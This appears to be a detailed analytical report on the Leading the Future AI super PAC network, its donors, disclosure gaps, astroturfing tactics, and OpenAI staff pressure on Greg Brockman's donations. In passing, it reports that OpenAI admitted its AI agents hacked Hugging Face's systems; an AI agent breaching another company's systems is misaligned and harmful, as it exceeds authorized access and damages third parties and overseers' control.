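Leading the Future started in late August 2025, almost ten months before Guardrails Alliance. The group said in its launch release, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), that it would help elect "pro-innovation candidates at scale" in both parties. It promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States in AI, and to oppose "those who support that agenda". It chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first states.

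Two political strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run the group. Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a Republican digital-campaign firm. Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and had been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, since 2023. Moore (2025) wrote in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that the group was copying the crypto industry's methods. Like Fairshake, it would combine super PACs with non-profits. It also planned scorecards for candidates, which Stand With Crypto, a separate project founded by the exchange Coinbase, had already used.

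The investor Ron Conway, one of the founding donors, already knew the risks of that model. He had given $500,000 to Fairshake but broke with it in 2024 because it bought $12 million of advertising for the Republican challenger to Senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat. He still joined Leading the Future, but by October 2026 he regretted that too, according to his aide Jay Carney, whom Hashim and Irwin cite.

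### How the network is organized

The main committee, also called Leading the Future, raises most of the money and passes much of it to affiliates. Think Big spends on Democratic contests and American Mission on Republican ones, so a Democrat can get help from a committee that isn't also advertising for Republicans. The main committee spent $13.35 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026). Almost all of that went to affiliates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported $5 million each for Think Big and American Mission, and $3 million for a state-level committee in Florida.

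Citation Needed argues that moving money through several committees obscures where it came from. Transfers between federal super PACs can still be traced with some patience, because each appears in an FEC report. Money is harder to trace through the non-profit, Build American AI. When it launched in October 2025, it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in FEC data that it had received only $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of that year. If the non-profit carried out its plan, most of the money came from later transfers or undisclosed donors.

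The network later added Building the Future, a super PAC that favors data centers. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that it had raised nothing by 30 September but had spent $2.51 million on one Republican Senate candidate by 1 December. Its money presumably arrived in October or later, too late for voters to learn much about the donors.

### Promises, receipts and the $140 million

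Reports on Leading the Future use several totals that measure different things.

| Date | Amount | What it counts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million | Money that donors had committed | Launch release |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million | Money the whole network said it had raised | The network's announcement |
| 30 June 2026 | $75.8 million | Super PAC receipts since the launch | FEC reports |
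| July to September 2026 | $0 | New donations to Leading the Future | FEC report |

The launch figure was the amount pledged, but journalists soon reported it as money already donated. In February 2026, CNN's Hadas Gold wrote in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Brockman and several of OpenAI's top investors had "collectively donated" more than $100 million. FEC reports at the time showed roughly half that.

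Some coverage reports the $75.8 million as the main committee's receipts, while Citation Needed reports it as the total for three super PACs. The distinction matters little because the two party committees get most of their money from the main one.

The Brockmans and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave nearly all of Leading the Future's $75.8 million. The Brockmans gave $25 million, or 33%. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to Transformer, or 66% between them. Everyone else gave less than $1 million in total, although the launch release described a coalition of leading AI companies and said other prominent firms were expected to join within weeks.

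The reports also show that donations to Leading the Future nearly stopped after March 2026. The committee had raised at least $50 million by the end of 2025 and took in $25.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, so less than $1 million of the $75.8 million arrived between April and June. Its large donors had therefore stopped giving before Guardrails Alliance launched and before any OpenAI employee's gift to that committee became public. By the third quarter, in which Hashim and Irwin found no new donations, giving had already been low for several months.

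The network's claim of more than $140 million exceeds the reported receipts by at least $64 million. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI or to state committees that don't report to the FEC. Some may be unpaid pledges, and the half of the Brockmans' pledge that they never paid would account for $25 million. The network has not published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $140 million it actually received.

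Leading the Future had plenty of money, however. The Intercept, an investigative news site, found $34 million in cash across the network's latest reports in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### The Brockmans' three sums of $25 million

Greg and Anna Brockman each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025. They each gave the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to FEC records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. The couple therefore gave super PACs $50 million that year, half of it to a group with no particular focus on AI.

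*OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that, according to Leading the Future, the Brockmans promised it $50 million. It received only the first $25 million. The Brockmans also paid a total of $50 million, but to two groups, so counting all of that as support for Leading the Future would double the actual amount.

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI executives' other political gifts in 2025 were mostly a few thousand dollars each. Sam Altman's largest was $7,000, to a fund for Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat.

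### The argument for one national law

Leading the Future's case starts from the value people already get from AI. In its launch release, the group cited the hundreds of millions of consumers who use AI products each week and the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on supporting infrastructure each year. On this view, a rule that delays a useful product does harm even if nobody can identify the people who went without it.

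The group sees state laws as the main source of such delay. In November 2025 Moffatt and Vlasto called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and let China win the race for AI leadership (Newsio, 2025). A week later the network began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws. Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, said there was "broad public demand for congressional action" (Newsio, *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025). Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, told NOTUS that the network would back leaders who would establish a "clear, consistent national framework" (*The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*).

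The best version of this argument is as much about regulators' expertise as about convenience. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and fifty state governments would have to compete with each other and with the companies to hire them. Build American AI made a similar point in May 2026 about an Illinois bill that required outside audits. It agreed that audits would be important but warned that they could become "politicized or ineffective" if bureaucracies without enough expertise ran them. A bad audit can make an unsafe model look safe, so people who want strict regulation also have reason to worry about this.

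A national law would also help small companies, which can't afford a compliance team for every state. That argument works better against broad state laws than against the RAISE Act or California's SB 53, which apply mainly to the largest developers. The warning about China also seems overstated for laws that rely mostly on disclosure.

The network's bigger weakness is how little it has said about the federal law it wants. Transformer found that Build American AI and its affiliates had never given concrete details of their national standard, even as some of their advertisements urged Congress to act. In April 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto said that the framework should protect "the safety of users, families, and communities", but a reader could still take "national framework" to mean mandatory testing or almost no requirements.

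In May the network endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who had all said that AI needs to be regulated, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These statements commit the candidates to little, but the endorsements count against the view that the network punishes any candidate who mentions regulation.

Greg Brockman's reasons for donating are less clear than the amounts. The launch release named him and his wife among the supporters of its case for innovation and American leadership, and both have said they acted in a personal capacity. Yildirim quotes a June 2026 Slack message in which he told colleagues he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it". He seems to have still wanted something like the group's goal but disliked its direction. His gift to MAGA Inc. is consistent with support for a single national policy, since Trump also opposed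 separate state rules. But that super PAC supports Trump's whole program, so Brockman may have had other motives.

Alex Bores took a less generous view of the donors' motives, telling NOTUS that $100 million was "just a [venture capital] investment" because their returns could be trillions. An AI company's president and its investors do have a financial interest in light regulation. That is a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are insincere.

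### Anonymous accounts, paid influencers and fear

Much of the criticism is about the network's methods. In early June 2026, after the watchdog group the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed several anonymous accounts on X, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind them. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign site opposing the network, alleges that one fake account, "Jonathan Doomer", called for political violence to discredit activists. The admission establishes that a vendor ran fake accounts, but not who ordered them or what they were for. Blaming a vendor is a limited defense, because an organization is responsible for checking what its contractors do for its cause.

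Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI had used vendors to cultivate "left-of-center" influencers, and that the resulting advertisements on TikTok and Instagram did not disclose who funded them. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, called this laundering the industry's talking points. The agency that carried out the campaign, which spread warnings about China, told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders.

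Build American AI has also promoted its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or about $1 per name. Political groups commonly buy advertisements to find supporters, and most of the names probably belong to real people. But signing up through an advertisement about beating China doesn't show much commitment to overriding state AI laws. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

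The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that the network pays for work through companies in a way that hides the consultants, pollsters and advertisers who did it, which the law requires committees to disclose. American Mission has reported spending $17.4 million through a Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big has reported spending $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Intercept analysis. Both sums cover a wide mix of services. Leading the Future says its practices are legal. The FEC lacked the quorum it needs to act on the complaint, so it did not rule before the election.

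The most serious charge against Leading the Future is intimidation, which John O'Farrell made in June. Brad Carson of Public First told NOTUS that his network wanted to reassure candidates that the "Death Star" would not destroy them for engaging with AI policy. Carson leads a rival group and was promoting its value to candidates. But Leading the Future had promised at its launch to oppose people as well as policies, which gave candidates reason to worry.

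Moffatt and Vlasto say they judge candidates on their commitment to a national framework. Most interest groups work this way, and a legislator has no right to be free of opposition. The intimidation charge is therefore strongest where the network hid its identity or its real subject, because voters could not weigh the source of the message. By September, Democrats also faced pressure to refuse the network's help. Around a hundred Democratic campaign staffers wrote to party leaders asking them to do so, and QuitGPT had gathered more than 50 organizations behind a similar pledge.

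### Endorsing the laws it had fought

In the spring of 2026 the network began to support state laws. Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, a safety bill for AI developers, after the legislature had passed it. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, although it was spending millions of dollars against Bores, who had co-written it. Months earlier, Moffatt and Vlasto had said the law would open the door to China.

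Transformer noticed that these changes followed OpenAI's. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability, but it withdrew its support after employees objected and endorsed SB 315 instead. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, now favored what he called "reverse federalism", in which similar laws in several large states become the model for a federal one. Build American AI's endorsement came shortly after OpenAI's. But the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

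That pattern is some evidence that OpenAI's views influenced the network, since the network moved away from its largest funder's position. A simpler explanation is that opposition had become useless. New York had already enacted its law, the Illinois bill had passed, and voters increasingly wanted AI rules. Endorsing a law after it passes concedes little, and the network could still ask Congress to replace it later.

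OpenAI itself went further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. Leading the Future had campaigned the previous autumn for Congress to override such laws.

### What connects OpenAI to the network

An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that the people setting up the super PAC in 2025 had asked Lehane for advice, but that he no longer has any role in it. Transformer reports that he was one of several people who advised on creating the super PACs and Build American AI. Before the launch, he held talks with Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Wikipedia summary in The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*. Lehane was a natural person to ask because many people credit him with designing the crypto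 industry's political strategy.

How much Lehane shaped the network is less certain. People in AI policy circles believe that he chose Vlasto as co-leader, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when Transformer asked. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, though, and no document or named witness has confirmed this. Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". OpenAI has also said that it had "not provided funding or any support" to the network. Even Lehane's acknowledged role is hard to reconcile with that statement, unless advice from the company's chief global affairs officer does not count as support.

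In a text message on 3 May 2026, Leamer told Transformer that he was funded by "four separate entities", and that "OpenAI is just one of them". In a later message he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI. Hunt replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make its decisions.

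The denials about funding are more convincing. Leamer himself said the money reached him through Leading the Future. That group's FEC reports would list OpenAI if the company had given, but reporting based on those filings names the Brockmans instead. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, as critics often do. The Tech Oversight Project, for example, calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded", although the Palantir connection is the company's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Lehane also told CNN in February that OpenAI stays out of such groups, including 501(c)(4)s, because it wants to control its own political spending. A direct gift to Build American AI would not show up in public records, but no evidence of one has emerged.

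Leamer's remark about "a say" is harder to dismiss. He ran one of the network's main organizations, so he was in a position to know whom its leaders listened to, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's role to a reporter. Hunt's answer doesn't quite contradict him, because Moffatt and Vlasto could hear what the donors wanted and still make every decision themselves. Super PACs may consult their donors, so this would not break the coordination rules.

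OpenAI went further than Hunt in its June statement, saying that it does not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into" its operations. That may be true of the company, but Brockman was both OpenAI's president and one of the network's largest donors, and his remark about turning the ship suggests he thought he had some influence over the network's direction.

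## Inside OpenAI: staff pressure and Brockman's decision to stop giving

Greg Brockman's remark about turning the ship comes from a Slack message he posted to OpenAI staff on 11 June 2026. He also told them that he and his wife had no plans to give Leading the Future any more money. Wired's story about employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance can't have caused this, because it came out almost five weeks after his message. The public didn't learn what he had told staff until 30 September, eleven weeks after the story, which made it easy to assume that the gifts had changed his mind. Staff had been complaining about his political giving since February, and those complaints may have influenced him.

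### Complaints, a memo and a tense meeting

In February Brockman told Wired that his donations served what he described as OpenAI's founding mission, to develop very capable AI and spread its benefits. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, later cited that defense against the company. The criticism has some merit, because OpenAI has a harder time calling its president's donations a private matter if they serve the company's mission.

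That month Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief, wrote staff a memo about political donations, in the same week that Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action. According to Gold, Lehane told employees that they could support whomever they liked but that OpenAI would not make similar donations anytime soon. He acknowledged that Brockman and several of the company's investors had funded Leading the Future.

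Employees who wanted stricter rules had little reason to be satisfied with this. Anthropic was funding a pro-regulation campaign in its own name, while the largest political donations from anyone at OpenAI had gone to President Trump's super PAC and to a network fighting state AI laws.

Also in February, Leading the Future told the New York Times that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The money did not arrive in that quarter or the next.

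By May the network's methods were in the news. The Midas Project had found that a contractor for Build American AI was using AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics, and Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge. A week later Taylor Lorenz reported the influencer campaign. Lehane told one outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". In an interview that month, Brockman said he did not agree with all the group's spending decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan cites.

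Employees then pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the network at a meeting that one of them described to Transformer as tense. That employee, who was not named, is the only source for the account of the meeting. Transformer does not report that anyone asked Brockman to stop giving. Staff had also complained to Lehane's team about some of the company's own policy decisions, and in the same period they objected to its support for the Illinois liability bill.

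### The 1 June statement

On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave employees a preview of a blog post on the company's politics, Lovely (2026) reported in the Semafor article *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. The post said, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It repeated that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, but admitted that such gifts "can raise questions about what OpenAI believes".

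OpenAI added that groups campaigning on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not disguise paid campaigns as spontaneous public movements, a practice known as astroturfing. It promised to tell the public if it changed its policy of not giving to super PACs.

Jason Wolfe, the alignment researcher who later gave to Guardrails Alliance, said he was happy with the statement and disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show the post to people who work in Congress. He also read it as criticism of Leading the Future's tactics. That reading is natural because Leading the Future was the only political group OpenAI named, though the company accused no one of astroturfing.

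Jain was responding to a practical problem. Roon, a well-known pseudonymous OpenAI employee, had argued online that Leading the Future and OpenAI's global affairs team held opposite views on certain issues. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI executives fund the group. This is one person's experience, but if it is typical, OpenAI researchers who favored regulation were working for a company that Congress saw as an opponent of regulation, whatever its own lobbyists said.

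Outside critics were less impressed than the staff. The Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its part in creating the Leading the Future network. That accusation goes too far as a description of the June post, in which OpenAI made no claim about who had created the network. But OpenAI did leave out Lehane's early advice, so someone who knew only the post would have thought the company had been less involved with the network than it was.

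Wolfe's later gift suggests that the statement settled only part of the dispute. OpenAI said that Leading the Future did not speak for the company, but this did not reduce the network's budget or change which candidates it opposed.

### The warning about Anthropic

Some employees also warned in a Slack thread that researchers might leave for Anthropic because of OpenAI's connection with Leading the Future. Kwon, a senior executive, replied in the thread.

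The warning was plausible. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported in July that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic and that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. Chang did not connect any of these departures to the super PAC, and researchers also change employers for money, computing power or a project they prefer.

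Still, even a few resignations over Brockman's politics could worry Kwon. A leading AI company depends on a small number of specialists, and losing some of them to its closest competitor would hurt. The contrast in February between the two companies' political money made Anthropic an obvious destination for anyone who cared about the issue.

### What Brockman told staff, and when the public found out

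Ten days after the blog post, Brockman wrote on Slack that he felt terrible that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

Brockman said he regretted the effect on OpenAI and its staff. In the passages reporters have quoted, he did not call the network's goals wrong or say he wished he had kept the first $25 million. The words "at this time" also left him free to give again later.

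Brockman never announced the decision publicly. FEC reports showed no second payment, but outsiders couldn't tell from them whether the money was late or never coming. The New York Times published the message on 30 September. Representatives of the Brockmans and Leading the Future declined to comment to the paper.

Employees had therefore known for more than three months. Steele's and Wolfe's gifts to Guardrails Alliance probably arrived in July, some weeks after the message. If the two had read it, they were not giving mainly to stop a second payment. They could still oppose Leading the Future, which kept the money it had already received and went on spending it.

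### Did employees force the decision?

Lovely says in the headline of his Semafor story that employees "forced" Brockman to back down. According to Stan, Guardrails Alliance said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led to the reversal. The group has an interest in saying so, since donors like to support a movement that wins. The dates help rule out possible causes that came too late to have led to the June message.

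| Possible cause | When | Could it explain the message of 11 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff complaints and the meeting with Lehane | February to May | Yes |
| Brockman's own doubts about the network's spending | By May | Yes |
| The warning about losing researchers to Anthropic | Around the 1 June statement | Yes |
| Employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance | Some by 30 June, others probably in July | Only if a gift came before 11 June and he knew about it |
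| Wired's story about the gifts | 15 July | No |
| OpenAI's admission that its agents had hacked Hugging Face | July | No |
| The Democratic campaign staffers' letter against Leading the Future | September | No |

Cerón Uribe's and Wu's donations had arrived by 30 June. Guardrails Alliance launched on 18 June, as The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) reported the next day. Any donation made before Brockman's message must therefore have come at least a week before the launch.

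That is possible, because political groups often collect money before they announce themselves. John O'Farrell wrote in the week of Brockman's message that people hoping to expose the AI lobby had already approached him. The dates in the committee's FEC report can show the order of events, but Fearn gives only the amounts.

But an early gift alone would not show much. The filing became public in mid-July, so Brockman could have reacted to a gift in June only if someone had told him about it privately, and no report says anyone did.

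The missing payment is harder to reconcile with the account that employees forced Brockman to stop giving. Leading the Future expected the money by 31 March, so it was already ten weeks late when he wrote to staff. The cause of the delay therefore predates the May meeting and the June statement. The February complaints might explain it, but so might something unrelated to OpenAI's staff. The delay is also weak evidence that he had already decided to stop, since he may not have decided against paying until May or June.

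A person familiar with the decision says Brockman also had his own concerns about the network's campaign against Alex Bores, which is consistent with what he said in his May interview. Those concerns could also explain the delay, since Gold noted in February that the group had already paid for advertisements against Bores.

Sources on both sides have reasons to tell the story their way. Someone close to Brockman might prefer to say he reversed course on his own judgment, while employees who had argued with him for months might want credit for changing his mind. The two explanations also overlap, because many staff disliked the same campaign. Brockman could have come to doubt his super PAC partly because colleagues he respected kept telling him what was wrong with it.

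The best evidence that staff influenced Brockman is his message to them. He told employees about his decision but never announced it publicly, and he said he regretted the distraction to "people here." He may have already decided for other reasons and explained himself out of consideration. Even so, if he did not care what his staff thought, he could have let the payment lapse and said nothing.

Internal pressure probably contributed to Brockman's decision to stop giving. A claim that employees forced him to stop would require evidence that he would otherwise have paid and that they left him no practical choice. Neither the message nor the dates establish that.

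The July donations could later have made it more embarrassing for Brockman to resume giving. The Hugging Face breach and growing public hostility to AI would have had the same effect. But there is no sign that he considered resuming, so nobody can say whether any of these events kept $25 million out of the election.

### Personal capacity and the company's reputation

OpenAI applies the same principle to Brockman, its president, and Cerón Uribe, a research engineer. Each may give his own money and speaks for himself when he does. This protects employees whose politics annoy management. If Brockman's gift were treated as a company matter because it concerned AI policy, OpenAI would have a harder time explaining why Cerón Uribe's was private.

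Bruce Freed warned that contributions by top executives can put a company at serious risk. His warning is about how customers, legislators and employees react to the money, so it can be true even if OpenAI is right about whose money it was. Fearn adds that it is especially difficult to separate a donor's giving from the company when the donor is still its president rather than a retired founder or passive investor. Brockman conceded much of this when he told staff that the network kept reflecting on the company.

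Teddy Schleifer, one of the New York Times reporters who disclosed Brockman's decision, has made a more cynical argument, which Obsolete quotes. He said that personal donations by executives let a company "have it both ways", because it can disown them when they are embarrassing and claim them when they are useful. Any company would have that incentive, and his argument doesn't show that OpenAI used Brockman's gift this way, although Kasten's account suggests that congressional offices linked the gift to OpenAI on their own.

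Lovely's conclusion in Obsolete went much further. He wrote in September, before the Times published Brockman's message, that OpenAI's leaders wanted to kill regulation by any means and were putting layers between the company and the dirty tricks done on its behalf. A leader following that plan would have little reason to withhold $25 million quietly, and OpenAI had by then endorsed a safety law it could have opposed. But Lovely also asked whether Brockman and Lehane were really powerless to redirect the network, and that question was still worth asking after the disclosure.

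On 21 October, Rozen reported for Reuters on the gap between OpenAI executives' calls for federal safety rules and the work of Leading the Future, the group Brockman had funded. The group was then spending millions on at least 48 House and Senate races. One of its candidates, Andy Barr of Kentucky, had said he supported federal legislation to block states from regulating AI. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" after setting up a super PAC to oppose candidates who favored it.

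Brockman had written on X in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Leading the Future also says it supports federal rules, so on paper his funding of the network is consistent with that statement. But the network also helped candidates who, according to Reuters, oppose restrictions on AI, and such candidates would make strong federal rules less likely.

The Reuters headline describes Leading the Future as a group that Brockman "funds", but that was out of date by October, because he had told staff four months earlier that he had no plans to give more. His decision did not recover the first $25 million, and there are no reports that he asked for it back. He had written of wanting to turn the ship, but he did not publicly ask the network to change course, which would have been an easy way to try. His personal spokesperson declined to discuss the donations with Reuters.

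### How OpenAI's policy positions moved

OpenAI's positions changed over the same months. In February Lehane favored a national framework but said the company had endorsed both state and federal bills. In the spring OpenAI stopped supporting the Illinois liability bill and endorsed the stronger SB 315. By September it was backing two bipartisan bills that would force AI companies to undergo independent audits, according to Yildirim. Lehane said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks to put safety first. OpenAI also endorsed an independent-auditing bill in California at the last moment, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

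Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation toward working with state legislators. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that there was "a lot of debate" inside the company but said its positions ultimately depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast its capabilities are advancing. People close to the AI companies instead told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable after a political backlash and several safety incidents, and now preferred to shape the rules.

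The Illinois reversal is the most useful test of staff influence because it came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't explain it. Staff had objected to the first bill in the preceding weeks, which makes their influence quite likely, although growing public support for AI rules could have had the same effect. The September endorsements are less informative because by then a serious safety failure, hostile voters and restless researchers would each have pushed the company in the same direction.

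OpenAI's explanation is also compatible with the employees' account, because the people who see what the technology can do are largely the researchers who were complaining. If they used what they saw in the laboratory to argue for regulation, then the company changed its position because of both the technology and pressure from staff.

The shift had limits. Yildirim notes that OpenAI backs the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians on data center standards and try to prevent moratoriums on construction. These plans resemble part of Leading the Future's program. The staff complaints that reporters describe were mainly about AI safety laws and the network's tactics, so OpenAI could satisfy many of its internal critics without giving up its interest in building data centers.

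Some people in Washington thought the researchers had become too powerful. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The source's remark is better evidence of frustration than of who made OpenAI's decisions, because officials who want a quick agreement have reason to resent a company whose scientists may object to it.

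### What protects employees who give

OpenAI's promise that staff may donate freely is a policy the company can change. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it would not stop a private employer from firing someone over a donation. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the California Labor Code provide much of that missing protection and are firmer than company policy.

Section 1101 bars employers from making or enforcing rules that keep employees out of politics or control their political activities. Section 1102 bars them from threatening to fire employees to make them take up, or give up, a particular course of political action. Violating either section is a misdemeanor, and an injured employee can sue for damages. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that the protection extends beyond party politics, so it should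 cover a gift to a super PAC that campaigns on a single issue.

If OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, had fired a California employee for giving to Guardrails Alliance, the employee would probably have had a good legal claim. But they would have had to prove that the donation was the reason, and few managers would write that down. It would be even harder to prove that OpenAI had denied them a promotion or a place on an important project because of a donation.

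The two sections may protect Brockman as well, since they refer to employees and make no exception for senior ones. A company rule against political gifts by executives might address Freed's concern, but it could be unlawful in California. The law does not prevent colleagues from telling an executive that his donations are harming the company, so persuasion was probably OpenAI's safest option.

For the most sought-after researchers, the bargaining power that Zhao Li described may matter more than the statute. Curi reports that competition for talent in 2025 drove top researchers' pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers also have unusual freedom to criticize their employers on X. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people. Lovely thinks this leverage also explains why OpenAI was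 fairly open about the Hugging Face attack, because hiding it would have turned employees against the company. But OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to disclose a breach of another company's systems.

Curi also pointed to a limit on OpenAI's tolerance of dissent. The company had just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. She dated the announcement to Thursday, 1 October. That date must be right for the first announcement, because her article reported the firings on 2 October. Some accounts give 9 October because of an Associated Press story, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

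The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute OpenAI's account of their firings and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". None of the three is among the named donors to Guardrails Alliance, and the dispute, as both sides describe it, concerns confidential information, not political giving. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged their former colleagues from openly disagreeing about safety.

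## Other political giving by OpenAI staff, and by staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe has made at least $428,000 in disclosed political donations, according to Fearn. Less than half of that, $200,000, went to Guardrails Alliance. He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, $14,000 to Scott Wiener, and $7,000 each to Alex Bores and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator running for the House.

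### Cerón Uribe's $428,000

Dream NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) dates his $200,000 donation to 23 April 2026, eight weeks before Guardrails Alliance launched and seven weeks before Greg Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give Leading the Future more money. So an OpenAI employee was already paying to counter the network's campaign against Bores that spring. The donation probably did not prompt Brockman's decision, because Dream NYC did not report it until 11 June, the day he messaged staff.

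By 3 June Dream NYC had raised $1,204,010. Cerón Uribe had given 17% of it, and Daniel Ziegler, a machine-learning researcher at Anthropic, had given 66%. Transformer lists $290,000 from Ziegler by the end of March, and the committee's own report lists another $500,000 on 5 May. Together, the two researchers, who work at rival companies, had given more than four-fifths of the money. Their share fell later. Dream NYC went on to spend about $2.48 million supporting Bores, so unless it ran up debts, it must have raised more than half of its money in the last three weeks before the primary.

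The $14,000 to Wiener looks wrong, because it is twice the $7,000 that one person may give a candidate for a primary and general election combined. Even a runoff would raise the limit by only $3,500.

Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations*, which covers Google staff, shows $14,000 to Bores from another donor, Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher who worked at Google DeepMind until July. The money appears as four contributions from two filings. The same page shows $7,000 to Wiener from "Alexander Turner" and another $7,000 from "Alex Turner". In all three cases the total is exactly twice the legal maximum, as one would expect if someone had counted the same payments twice.

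This can happen when a donor gives through a conduit, a platform such as ActBlue that collects money for campaigns and passes it on. The conduit and the campaign both report the gift. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, its software follows earmarked gifts through conduits to find the final recipient, so it has to match entries for the same payment. It could miss a match if the entries spell the donor's name differently.

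Cerón Uribe may instead have overpaid by mistake, and the campaign would then have had to return the excess or lawfully reassign it. Campaigns report refunds separately from receipts, so a tally of receipts would still show $14,000. The extra entries may also come from the FEC data rather than Transformer's software. Mission Local attributes to Turner at least half of the roughly $19,000 that four DeepMind employees gave Wiener, and that share is also more than one person may give.

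Whichever explanation is right, Wiener's campaign could normally keep only $7,000 from Cerón Uribe. $421,000 is therefore a safer figure for his total, although Fearn added the listed entries correctly. The correction matters little because the two super PAC gifts make up about 95% of the lower figure.

### OpenAI employees' gifts to candidates

Pho and Waldron analyzed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000 and 17 gave Wiener a total of $93,000. Donors to each candidate gave about $5,400 on average, not far below the maximum.

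Many of these donors gave to both candidates. Transformer's *OpenAI* page from early June named the donors known at that point, of whom eight had given to Bores and nine to Wiener. Six had given to both, so there were 11 donors in total. The later counts of 16 and 17 may overlap in the same way, so the total is between 17 and 33 of OpenAI's thousands of employees.

Fearn cites a higher figure from Transformer, which found that people listing OpenAI as their employer had given about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel. Mission Local's two totals add up to $179,000. Most of the roughly $41,000 difference is probably money for Rutinel, whom Mission Local left out. Some of it could also come from a duplicated gift like the one to Wiener, or from different decisions about who counts as an OpenAI employee.

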